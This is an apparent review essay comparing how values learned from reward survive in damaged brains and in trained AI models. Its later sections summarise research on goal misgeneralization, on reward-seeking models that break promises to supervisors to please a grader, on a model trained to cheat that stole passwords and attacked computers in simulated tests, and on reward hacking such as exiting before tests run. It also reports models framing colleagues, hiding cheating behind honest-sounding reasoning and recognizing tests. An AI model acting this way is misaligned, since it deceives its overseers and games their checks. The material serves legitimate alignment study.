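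Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. The advantage $A$ is the reward $R$ minus a baseline $b$, which is usually the expected reward. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. An action becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Like the reward prediction error in the brain, the advantage compares a reward with an expectation.

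Suppose a model chooses between left and right using a single weight $\theta$, and picks left with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ it picks each side half the time. Left earns a reward of 1, right earns 0, the baseline is 0.5 and the learning rate is 1. If the model picks left, the advantage and the gradient are both 0.5, so $\theta$ rises by their product, 0.25, and $p$ rises to 56 percent. If it picks right, both are −0.5, so $\theta$ rises by the same amount. But if both sides earned 0.5, the advantage would be zero and $\theta$ would not change, whichever side the model picked.

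Now suppose that training has raised the probability of left to 90 percent, and the reward stops. Averaged over the model's choices, the change in the weight is

$$\eta\, p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{left}} - R_{\text{right}})$$

When both rewards are zero, the weight doesn't change on average. An outdated baseline may move it up or down at random for a while, but nothing steadily returns the model to choosing both options equally often. Many training programs learn the baseline as a value estimate. That estimate would fall to zero, as a rat's does during extinction, while the model kept choosing left.

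A rat stops pressing a lever that no longer gives a reward partly because other activities are more rewarding. Under this rule, a learned preference fades steadily only if an alternative yields a higher reward. For example, if choosing left carried an effort penalty of 0.1, the average change would be $0.09 \times (-0.1) = -0.009$ per choice, and the model would slowly stop choosing left.

Developers usually fix a model's weights when they release it. After that, no program calculates a reward, but a model that learned from reward to pick left nine times in ten keeps doing so. If such a preference counts as a value, values learned from reward persist without it in every model released with fixed weights. But they persist because the developers stopped the learning, so this tells us little about a brain that keeps learning after its reward signals fail.

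### Reward and intelligence

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that maximizing reward in a rich enough environment would produce most or all of the abilities that people call intelligence. A squirrel that seeks only to avoid hunger still has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. The game-playing program AlphaZero received a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the game ended, yet it discovered new opening sequences in Go.

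The proposal concerns abilities more than goals. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness and one rewarded for its users' approval would both have to learn to see, grasp and remember. Silver and colleagues distinguish their proposal from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that rewards can represent any goal.

As an account of motivation, though, the proposal implies that everything the squirrel does is a means to reward. By that reasoning, a person who lost all reward signals would keep many skills but have nothing to use them for. They would also stop learning, since Silver and colleagues consider learning impossible in a long stream of experience without feedback along the way. Habib's retired police officer, who seemed to want nothing, comes close to this description. The professor who went on teaching fits it less well, although habit could explain his teaching. The proposal does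 not specify how a reward-maximizing system works inside, so it is compatible with almost any pattern of what survives and what is lost. A single reward number is harder to reconcile with the evidence that liking, wanting and the response to bad outcomes can fail separately.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect the next AI systems to learn for as long as they run, from measurable events in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results, instead of from people's judgments of each answer. Because one fixed measurement would be a poor guide to what a user wants, they suggest a second network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal, and changes the mix when the user is dissatisfied. This design lets the user correct a faulty reward. Ms. A's neurologist eventually made a similar correction by stopping her pramipexole, but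 only after two years in which her own judgment had failed to correct the problem.

### Reward as the builder of goals

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes a system's goals without becoming its goal. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot's computations are about trash when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens its tendency to seek out trash. Later the robot learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would train itself to press buttons and would put away less trash. A robot that wants the trash put away therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks most people likewise avoid artificial pleasures because they already care about other things.

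Turner accepts that some people care about reward itself. He thinks most people, if offered either a pizza without the pleasure or the pleasure without the pizza, would take the pleasure. He also limits his argument to methods like the policy-gradient rule. Critics reply that people plan, and that a system which plans by predicting reward may well pursue reward. They add that even a policy-gradient method could produce a model that plans this way.

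In 2025 Turner also conceded that language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doubts that ordinary training will produce a system that reliably prefers reward to completing its task. The evidence is shifting against him, since Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model increasingly sided with what it believed its grader rewarded.

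On Turner's account, a person whose reward signals stopped would keep the values they had at that moment, because reward changes values but does not sustain them. A faulty signal would be worse than none, because every experience would then train the person wrongly. Aberrant learning supports this, since mice given dopamine blockers while they practiced balancing ended up worse at it than beginners.

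KD, the patient with strokes in the globus pallidus, is harder to explain, because his response to reward depended on whether he was taking dopamine drugs. In the policy-gradient rule, reward arrives after an action and can affect only later ones. Turner could reply that dopamine's effect on acting is separate from reward. That seems right, but it would mean that much of the evidence on apathy doesn't test his account.

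### Shard theory

Also in 2022, Quintin Pope and Turner developed this idea into shard theory. A shard is a piece of learned decision-making that becomes active in situations like those in which reward formed it. A toddler who has enjoyed juice acquires a juice shard, which makes the toddler more likely to choose plans that lead to juice. Other shards favor other plans, and the toddler's behavior depends on their combined influence. Because genes can't specify where a brain will store a concept it hasn't yet learned, such as death, Pope and Turner infer that genes supply only simple rewards and a way of learning, and that experience builds the rest.

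If values are shards, they should weaken one at a time, depending on which situations a person encounters while the reward signal is faulty. Some clinical evidence fits this prediction. Dopamine drugs can strengthen a few urges in patients who remain apathetic, and Mr. B.'s musical tastes changed with the current, as if it determined which shard was active.

However, the police officer and KD lost initiative in nearly everything soon after their strokes, before bad experiences could have weakened each shard in turn. A reader of the theory pointed out its resemblance to the lamprey, a primitive fish whose brain regions send competing bids to the striatum, which selects the strongest. The circuit blocks all actions until the striatum selects one. Damage to such a selector could stop all the shards from producing actions without altering the shards themselves. This would also explain why KD's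 interests returned with a drug, if the drug got the selector working again. But while the selector is damaged, a patient's inactivity doesn't show which shards remain, so the theory would need another way to detect them.

Turner still described learned motives as shards in 2025. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes lists shard theory among several explanations of human behavior that he considers wrong, vague or otherwise unsatisfying. He proposes instead that the human brain has an innate "Approval Reward," which plays a large part in people's social lives, morality and self-image.

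### Desires that reward keeps revising

Byrnes thinks the brain runs two learning processes throughout life. One learns how the world works, and the other adjusts desires to match innate rewards, such as relief from pain, food when hungry and several social rewards. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only a person's beliefs, while enjoying a new activity makes them want to repeat it. Byrnes (2025) adds in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that people with depression may also lose desires this way, if they start to find old pleasures unpleasant.

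The essay is mainly about a future AI built on the same plan. The longer reward adjusts such a system's desires, the more closely they will fit the reward's flaws. For example, if human approval earns reward, the system may learn to force people to approve. A developer could stop the adjustment at some point by setting its learning rate to zero. Byrnes considers this too crude, partly because the frozen desires might not extend sensibly to ideas that are new to the system.

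This account makes different predictions for different kinds of loss. If a patient's rewards fell to zero while the second process kept running, each disappointing experience would weaken a desire. If the second process stopped, the patient would keep their old desires but form no new ones. Rats and mice with too little dopamine signaling kept working for food but gradually declined, which matches the first prediction. The apathy that appeared months after surgeons implanted stimulators may match it too. Rose R.'s fondness for the songs of 1926 would match the second prediction, if Sacks described her accurately. The account is harder to reconcile with depressed people who rate their goals as highly as anyone else does, unless those ratings stay high because people like to think of themselves as caring parents or loyal friends.

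Byrnes also suggests that the brain pauses some of this learning, and that the part that learns compassion updates only when the senses detect another person. People therefore would not unlearn compassion by thinking about those who are absent. This leads to the testable prediction that a father with anhedonia who feels nothing when he thinks of his distant daughter should go on caring about her for years, but that his concern should weaken if he visits her repeatedly and still feels nothing.

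People can also protect a desire by avoiding whatever would change it. Byrnes has never smoked, for fear of starting to want cigarettes. By the same logic, a music lover who temporarily gets no pleasure from music might do better to skip concerts until the pleasure returns. The advice in behavioral activation is the opposite, to keep going. Which advice is better depends on whether the person has lost the pleasure itself or only the anticipation of it.

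### Values learned from language

In a 2023 essay, Beren Millidge, who studied neuroscience and machine learning, argued that human values are mostly concepts that the brain learns by predicting language, much as a language model does. A child hears adults call things fair, brave or disgusting, and learns how those words connect. Reward has a smaller role in his account, helping to tie the concepts to behavior, as when a parent praises a child for sharing. Once people have food and shelter, strong innate rewards become rare, and people often choose by asking what someone like them should do. Millidge also thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can overrule an innate signal, which is why a photograph of a snake is less frightening than a real one.

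A patient without reward signals should then keep their values as concepts, be able to describe them, and still act on some of them by reasoning about what they ought to do. The professor who taught out of duty fits this description almost exactly. The students in Anderson and colleagues' study fit too, because those with more depressive symptoms still considered their goals important.

The two young adults whose prefrontal cortex was damaged in infancy are evidence against Millidge's view. They must have heard plenty about right and wrong at home, yet they reasoned poorly about moral problems. In Millidge's model the prefrontal cortex plans and links concepts to reward, so damage there could explain why they behaved badly, but it doesn't so easily explain their poor answers about imaginary cases, since answering those should require only the concepts.

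A person may have the concept of a value without caring about it. KD presumably still had the concept of being a music lover, but he never set up his music system, and a dopamine drug revived his interest in events without teaching him any new concepts. Experiments on rats and mice can't settle whether this is so, since these animals have preferences but no language.

### Differences between brains and trained models

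The largest difference is that dopamine affects what an animal is doing now as well as what it learns, as KD's quick response to L-dopa suggests. A released language model has no corresponding signal. Its developers could delete every record of past rewards, and it would answer the next question the same way. A model's normal behavior without reward is therefore no evidence that an apathetic patient still cares.

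A brain keeps learning even with too little dopamine, so what a patient wants ten years after an injury depends on both the original damage and the experience since. A model with fixed weights doesn't accumulate experience in this way. It can adapt within a conversation, which Silver and Sutton count as a kind of learning, but in most systems little or nothing carries over to the next conversation.

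Language models also get much of their character before they receive any reward. Developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. RLHF Book's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* repeats AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison, in which this first stage is the cake, training on example answers is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. The lecture adds that reinforcement learning may take a larger share of the computing power for models that work as agents.

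Byrnes (2026) argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* that language models still get most of their abilities from imitating human text. One reader explained that a model learns something from every word of human text it predicts, while in reinforcement learning a pass-or-fail score on a thousand-word answer gives it at most one bit of information. On this view, reinforcement learning may mainly teach a model when to use methods of reasoning it already has.

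If reward contributed only a small part of the model's character, removing it would leave most of that character in place. That would not show that human values don't need reward, because reward may have built far more of them. Millidge would say that people also get most of their values from language, so this difference between humans and models is smaller on his account than on Byrnes's.

### The AI system most like a patient

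A better comparison is a system that keeps learning from reward while people use it. Silver and Sutton imagine a health assistant that tracks a user's sleep, activity and heart rate for months and adjusts its advice. Suppose the user's watch breaks and always reports the same heart rate. If heart rate is the only reward, all advice now gets the same reward. If the assistant also learns by the policy-gradient rule, how it chooses advice should stay roughly the same.

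Suppose instead that the watch exaggerates the heart rate after exercise. The assistant will learn to stop recommending exercise, and will need new experience to unlearn this once the user replaces the watch. This is close to aberrant learning. But the assistant could also notice the fault. Silver and Sutton expect such systems to predict the effects of their actions, and a user who reports feeling fitter while the readings get worse gives the assistant a reason to doubt the watch.

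Silver is now trying to build a lifelong learner. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that Silver's London company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that has invested in the company, describes systems that learn continuously. Huang and Lin, two of the company's private investors, say in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that its planned "superlearner" will have no pretraining and will not imitate anyone.

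| | Source of its goals before reward training | Does reward change it during use? | Likely first effect of losing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with damaged reward signaling | Innate drives; language and imitation add to them alongside reward | Yes | Often less drive, then gradual changes in what they want |
| Released language model | Mostly human text | No | None |
| Language model that keeps learning from reward | Mostly human text | Yes | Little change, then changes that depend on the fault |
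| Superlearner | Only what its designers build in | Yes | Little change, then changes that depend on the fault |

The superlearner would be the purest test of whether goals that came from reward can outlast it, because it could not have learned them from text. But a system that first learned from people and still learns from reward is a closer model of an adult patient, because patients also learned much of what they care about from other people. It would be an even closer model if it stored value estimates and could plan.

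Even that system would not become apathetic if its reward failed. It would keep working at full speed, whereas a patient might sit on a bench until sunset. A developer could reduce this difference by making the system's speed depend on its average reward, much as background dopamine sets the speed of action in Niv and colleagues' model. If the reward then failed, the system would slow down on all tasks at once, before any of its learned preferences had changed.

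## What trained AI systems do when reward is removed or changed

To find out what a model pursues once its weights are fixed, experimenters separate things that always appeared together in training and observe which one the model follows.

### A goal that no longer earns anything

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a program starts at the left of each level, dodges monsters and lava, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes programs trained on levels where the coin was always by the wall at the far right. When researchers then put the coin in random places, the programs still played competently but generally ignored it and ran to the wall, where there was no reward. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers meant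 to reward.

The number of coins a program collects can be a poor measure of whether it seeks them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59 percent of the test levels, but a baseline program got it in 55.5 percent, mostly by running into it on the way. The small difference could come from better dodging rather than a preference for coins.

Every reward in training fitted two goals equally well, getting the coin and reaching the wall. If the pattern of rewards alone determined a program's values, there would be no fact about which goal it valued, yet its behavior clearly favored the wall. Something other than the rewards must have determined this, such as which goal was easier for the network to learn. A small change in training was enough to change the outcome. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a program trained with coins scattered over the last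 fifth of each level learned to go for coins anywhere. Children's rewards can be just as ambiguous. A girl whose parents praise her only for good grades may come to care about learning, grades or praise, and nobody can tell which until she has to choose between them.

*CoinRun* also describes a program that used a different algorithm and corrected its goal without any new reward. It kept learning on the levels with moved coins, where it received no information about reward, and ended up pursuing the coin. A cache should be unable to correct itself this way. But the coin was already one of the two goals that the old rewards supported, so the program may only have reinterpreted its past rewards, which the database reply allows for.

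### Language models that follow the grader

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores its answers. The grader's approval comes with every reward, as the wall did in the coin game, so a model could learn to pursue approval instead of what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these two goals by changing what a model believed about its grader.

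Researchers took checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, from a run that taught OpenAI's o3 new abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented articles and papers. In one copy's texts, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's texts reverse these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could not finish without a certain tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

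| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended mostly on what it thought would earn reward. In 14 coding evaluations, the model's beliefs about what the grader preferred also tended to have more influence on trivial choices, such as quotation mark style, as training progressed. The influence of its beliefs about what users or OpenAI's leadership preferred did not grow in this way when the grader was not involved.

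This experiment changed a belief about reward while the reward itself stayed the same. Similarly, the salt-deprived rats changed their behavior toward a lever before they had tasted salt while deprived. A stable aim of satisfying the grader, combined with a new belief about how to do so, can explain the late checkpoint's behavior, but a stored habit of honesty or dishonesty can't.

A model's written reasoning does not always reveal whether it is seeking reward. On evaluations designed to detect reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of cases but acted to suit it in 39 to 42 percent. Models also recognize some tests. When the researchers stated the conflict between grader and user in the prompt, the newer model GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code as the user wanted.

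A grader can also be absent. For *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a large model in 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, stole passwords and attacked other organizations' computers to get an answer key, even after it had described the target as real. The checkpoint they started from never launched an unauthorized attack in these simulations, so the training is the likely cause.

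Yet Hacker-Opus behaved well in tests that had no clear grader and no misconduct that would score highly. It also showed no sign of trying to protect itself or of seeking reward beyond the current task. Shard theory would predict this of a motive that formed in graded tasks. If so, the model's earlier values might have survived and taken over whenever there was no apparent grader. But a model driven only by scores could also behave well in these tests, because misconduct would not earn it a high score. To tell these possibilities apart, Qi and colleagues would need tests in which behaving well means forgoing some goal other than a high score.

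### What later training changes

After learning to predict text, a language model is usually trained to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization often follows, making the model more likely to give answers that people or other models preferred to an alternative. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of four small models through both stages. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and used another model to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

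Fine-tuning moved a model's stated opinions toward those in its training examples, and the change came early. This happened with two datasets that weren't meant to teach opinions. One, drawn from real conversations with a chatbot, was 72 percent neutral. When a Llama model with 3 billion weights trained on it, the neutral share of the model's answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The other dataset was 67 percent supportive, and training on it made the same model more supportive.

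Preference optimization with two widely used datasets then changed the model's opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, but that may understate it, because support for action on climate change rose by as much as 27 points. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually differ in style rather than opinion, so the training provides little signal for changing those opinions.

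To test whether a clearer signal would have a larger effect, the researchers wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides and marked the supportive answer as preferred. The effect depended on the training algorithm. On immigration, the Llama model's support rose by 53 points with DPO and by 15 with SimPO. It did not change with PPO, the only one of the three that trains a separate model to calculate a reward.

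PPO had so little effect because it also penalizes the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version. For each question $x$ and answer $y$, the ideal result of this kind of training is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the probabilities before reward training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a fine-tuned model gives a supportive answer 20 percent of the time and an opposing answer 80 percent of the time, and the supportive answer has a reward 1 higher. The odds of support start at 0.25, and training multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$. Support rises to only 23 percent with a strong penalty of $\beta = 5$, but to 97 percent with a weak penalty of $\beta = 0.2$.

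If the reward then falls to zero and training continues, the exponential becomes 1 and the optimum returns to the old 20 percent. Without the penalty, the policy-gradient rule would leave the new opinion roughly unchanged. So whether a preference learned from reward needs continued reward depends on what else the training does. A penalty of this kind pulls the model back toward the opinions it learned from examples once the reward is gone.

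These are all stated opinions. Bhatia and colleagues did not test whether a model that had become more supportive of climate action would book its user a train instead of a flight.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares finished versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions trained only with text prediction and supervised fine-tuning. The two kinds scored similarly on refusing harmful requests and on moral dilemmas, and they cheated about as often when asked to speed up a program. The researchers warn against applying this result to other model families, and Hacker-Opus's behavior did change drastically when reinforcement learning rewarded cheating often enough.

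Deleting the training examples that seem to instill a trait often fails to prevent it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* considers seven possible reasons, discussing traits such as negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. A trait can evidently have more than one source, so it may survive the loss of the most obvious one. A human value could survive the loss of reward for the same reason, without being a stored copy of anything that reward taught.

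### The same reward, different values

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's training environments also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four openly available models. The main reward was for passing a program's tests, and a model could earn it by solving the problem or by using one of three tricks, such as making the program exit before the tests ran.

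In one version, the prompt described the tricks but told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most settings, but not all of them became generally malicious. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, misbehaved barely more than before in the other tests, while a version of Olmo, a fully open model, framed a colleague in 27 percent of the trials in one test.

In another version, models learned about the tricks from invented documents. Golechha and colleagues trained the smallest Olmo model this way twice, changing only the random seed. One copy framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials and the other in 39 percent. Some of the misbehavior arose without reward, since two of the four models behaved measurably worse after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had found no such effect.

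The models' accounts of their work also did not always match what they did. With a stronger penalty for changing, the larger Olmo model more often cheated while describing an honest attempt to solve the problem in its written reasoning. An observer who relied on that reasoning would have attributed to the model a value that its behavior contradicted.

Changing only the prompt during training can change what a model learns from the same material. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. The resulting models very rarely showed this malice under ordinary prompts. But they had still learned it, because telling them "You are evil" readily brought it out, and a prompt saying only that they write insecure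 code did so to some degree.

Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a mathematical explanation. Suppose training pushes a model to cheat 90 percent of the time. If the model cheats 10 percent of the time at the start, training has to raise the rate by 80 points. If the training prompt asks the model to cheat and this raises the starting rate to 80 percent, training adds only 10 points. If half of that change carries over to ordinary prompts, cheating there rises by 5 points. Similarly, an animal learns nothing from a reward it fully expects. As the explanation predicts, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which elicit more of the bad behavior before training protect better against it.

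The same mechanism can block good behavior. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a case where the special prompt kept a model from learning a trait its trainers wanted. It also cites work in which both wanted and unwanted traits came to depend on features of the training prompt, and evidence that harmless prompts resembling the original instruction can still trigger the misbehavior.

These results are evidence against inferring a model's values from its reward alone. The policy gradient depends on the model and its prompt as well as the reward, so the same reward for cheating can strengthen "cheat when someone asks you to" in one model and "cheat" in another. People make this distinction easily, as when an actor wins applause for playing a murderer without coming to approve of murder.

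Two models trained under the same scoring rule do not receive the same rewards, because each tries different things and builds up its own record. A defender of the ground-truth claim could therefore attribute the difference between the two copies of Olmo to their different rewards. Different records can't explain the results of Tan and colleagues, who changed the prompt and kept the examples, but those models learned by imitation and received no reward. A decisive experiment would record every action and reward from one training run, then train two copies of a model on that record under different prompts. If the copies ended up with different values, those values could not consist of the rewards alone.

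### Switching off units that predict reward

Researchers can set chosen units inside an AI model to zero, whereas a surgeon cannot remove a person's value estimates and leave everything else. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for units whose activity predicts, before the model writes anything, whether it will answer a question correctly. They found that fewer than 1 percent of the units in a layer were enough for the prediction, and called these units "value neurons." They also found "dopamine neurons," whose activity follows jumps and drops in the chance of success as the model works.

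They then switched off the top 1 percent of value neurons in the second layer of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. These were its percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 75.2 | 37.0 |
| School mathematics | 93.0 | 52.8 |
| Science questions | 82.2 | 66.2 |
| Recall of facts, first test | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| Recall of facts, second test | 27.2 | 24.2 |

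In the fifth layer, the same operation cut the competition score to 1.2 percent, while switching off randomly chosen units barely affected the score. Switching off value neurons in an early layer also stopped the dopamine neurons in later layers from tracking surprises.

After the chosen units were damaged, the model lost much of its ability to reason but kept its knowledge of facts. Xu and colleagues caution that these units may overlap with units that are simply very active, which would make the damage less specific than it appears. The units' names can also mislead, since a "value neuron" carries only a value estimate. Nobody checked whether the damaged model still preferred the same things.

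An earlier experiment switched off something closer to a reward prediction error. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a game in which it chose left or right twice per round and learned from the rewards listed in its prompt. One internal feature rose and fell with the prediction error, although the model had only learned to predict text. Switching off that feature made the model learn the game significantly worse, while switching off an unrelated feature did not. This resembles the impaired learning of animals without dopamine, but the experiment didn't involve any preference the model had before the game.

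In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured the preferences of Google's Gemma-3-27B from its behavior rather than its stated opinions. They offered the model thousands of pairs of tasks and recorded which task in each pair it carried out. They then found a pattern in the model's internal activity, a "preference vector," that predicted its choices. When they added the vector to the activity for one task and subtracted it from the activity for the other, the model picked a given task about 1 percent or 99 percent of the time, depending on which task's activity they added it to.

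In this model, stated willingness and behavior changed together. Pushing the vector down or up moved the model's rating of its own willingness between 0 and 12, beyond both ends of the intended 1-to-10 scale. Pushing it up also raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 percent.

Removing the vector changed the model's choice in only 1 to 2 percent of pairs, whereas removing a random pattern of the same kind changed 4 to 25 percent of choices. Gilg and colleagues think the model's preferences are probably spread over many patterns, so it can do without this one, though losing any single pattern may also be too small a change to matter. Either way, a signal that can determine a choice when researchers artificially activate it may be unnecessary for normal choices. Similarly, Mr. B.'s passion for Johnny Cash during deep brain stimulation does not show that his other tastes depended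 on the stimulated site.

The result may not hold for other models, since steering a much larger Qwen model the same way hardly affected its choices. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) did shift another model's choices by steering along a direction that distinguishes pain from pleasure, but they too added a signal rather than removing one.

None of these experiments disabled units that predict reward and then measured preferences, but combining the methods of Xu and Gilg would make this possible. Researchers would first record how an openly available model rates various tasks, which task in each pair it carries out, and what it does with free time and no instructions. They would then switch off its value neurons and repeat the measurements. The pairs should contain tasks of equal difficulty, because a model that can no longer predict failure might stop avoiding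 hard tasks even if its preferences haven't changed. Researchers would also damage a second copy of the model elsewhere until it reasons equally badly, to measure how much of any change comes from impaired reasoning.

If the model's choices held steady, its preferences would not depend on its predictions of reward. If its ratings held steady but its choices became random, it would resemble a patient who recites old opinions. The researchers could also use examples, without reward, to train the damaged model to favor a kind of task it had been indifferent to. If the new preference showed up in its choices as well as its ratings, it could not be a copy of anything stored before the damage.
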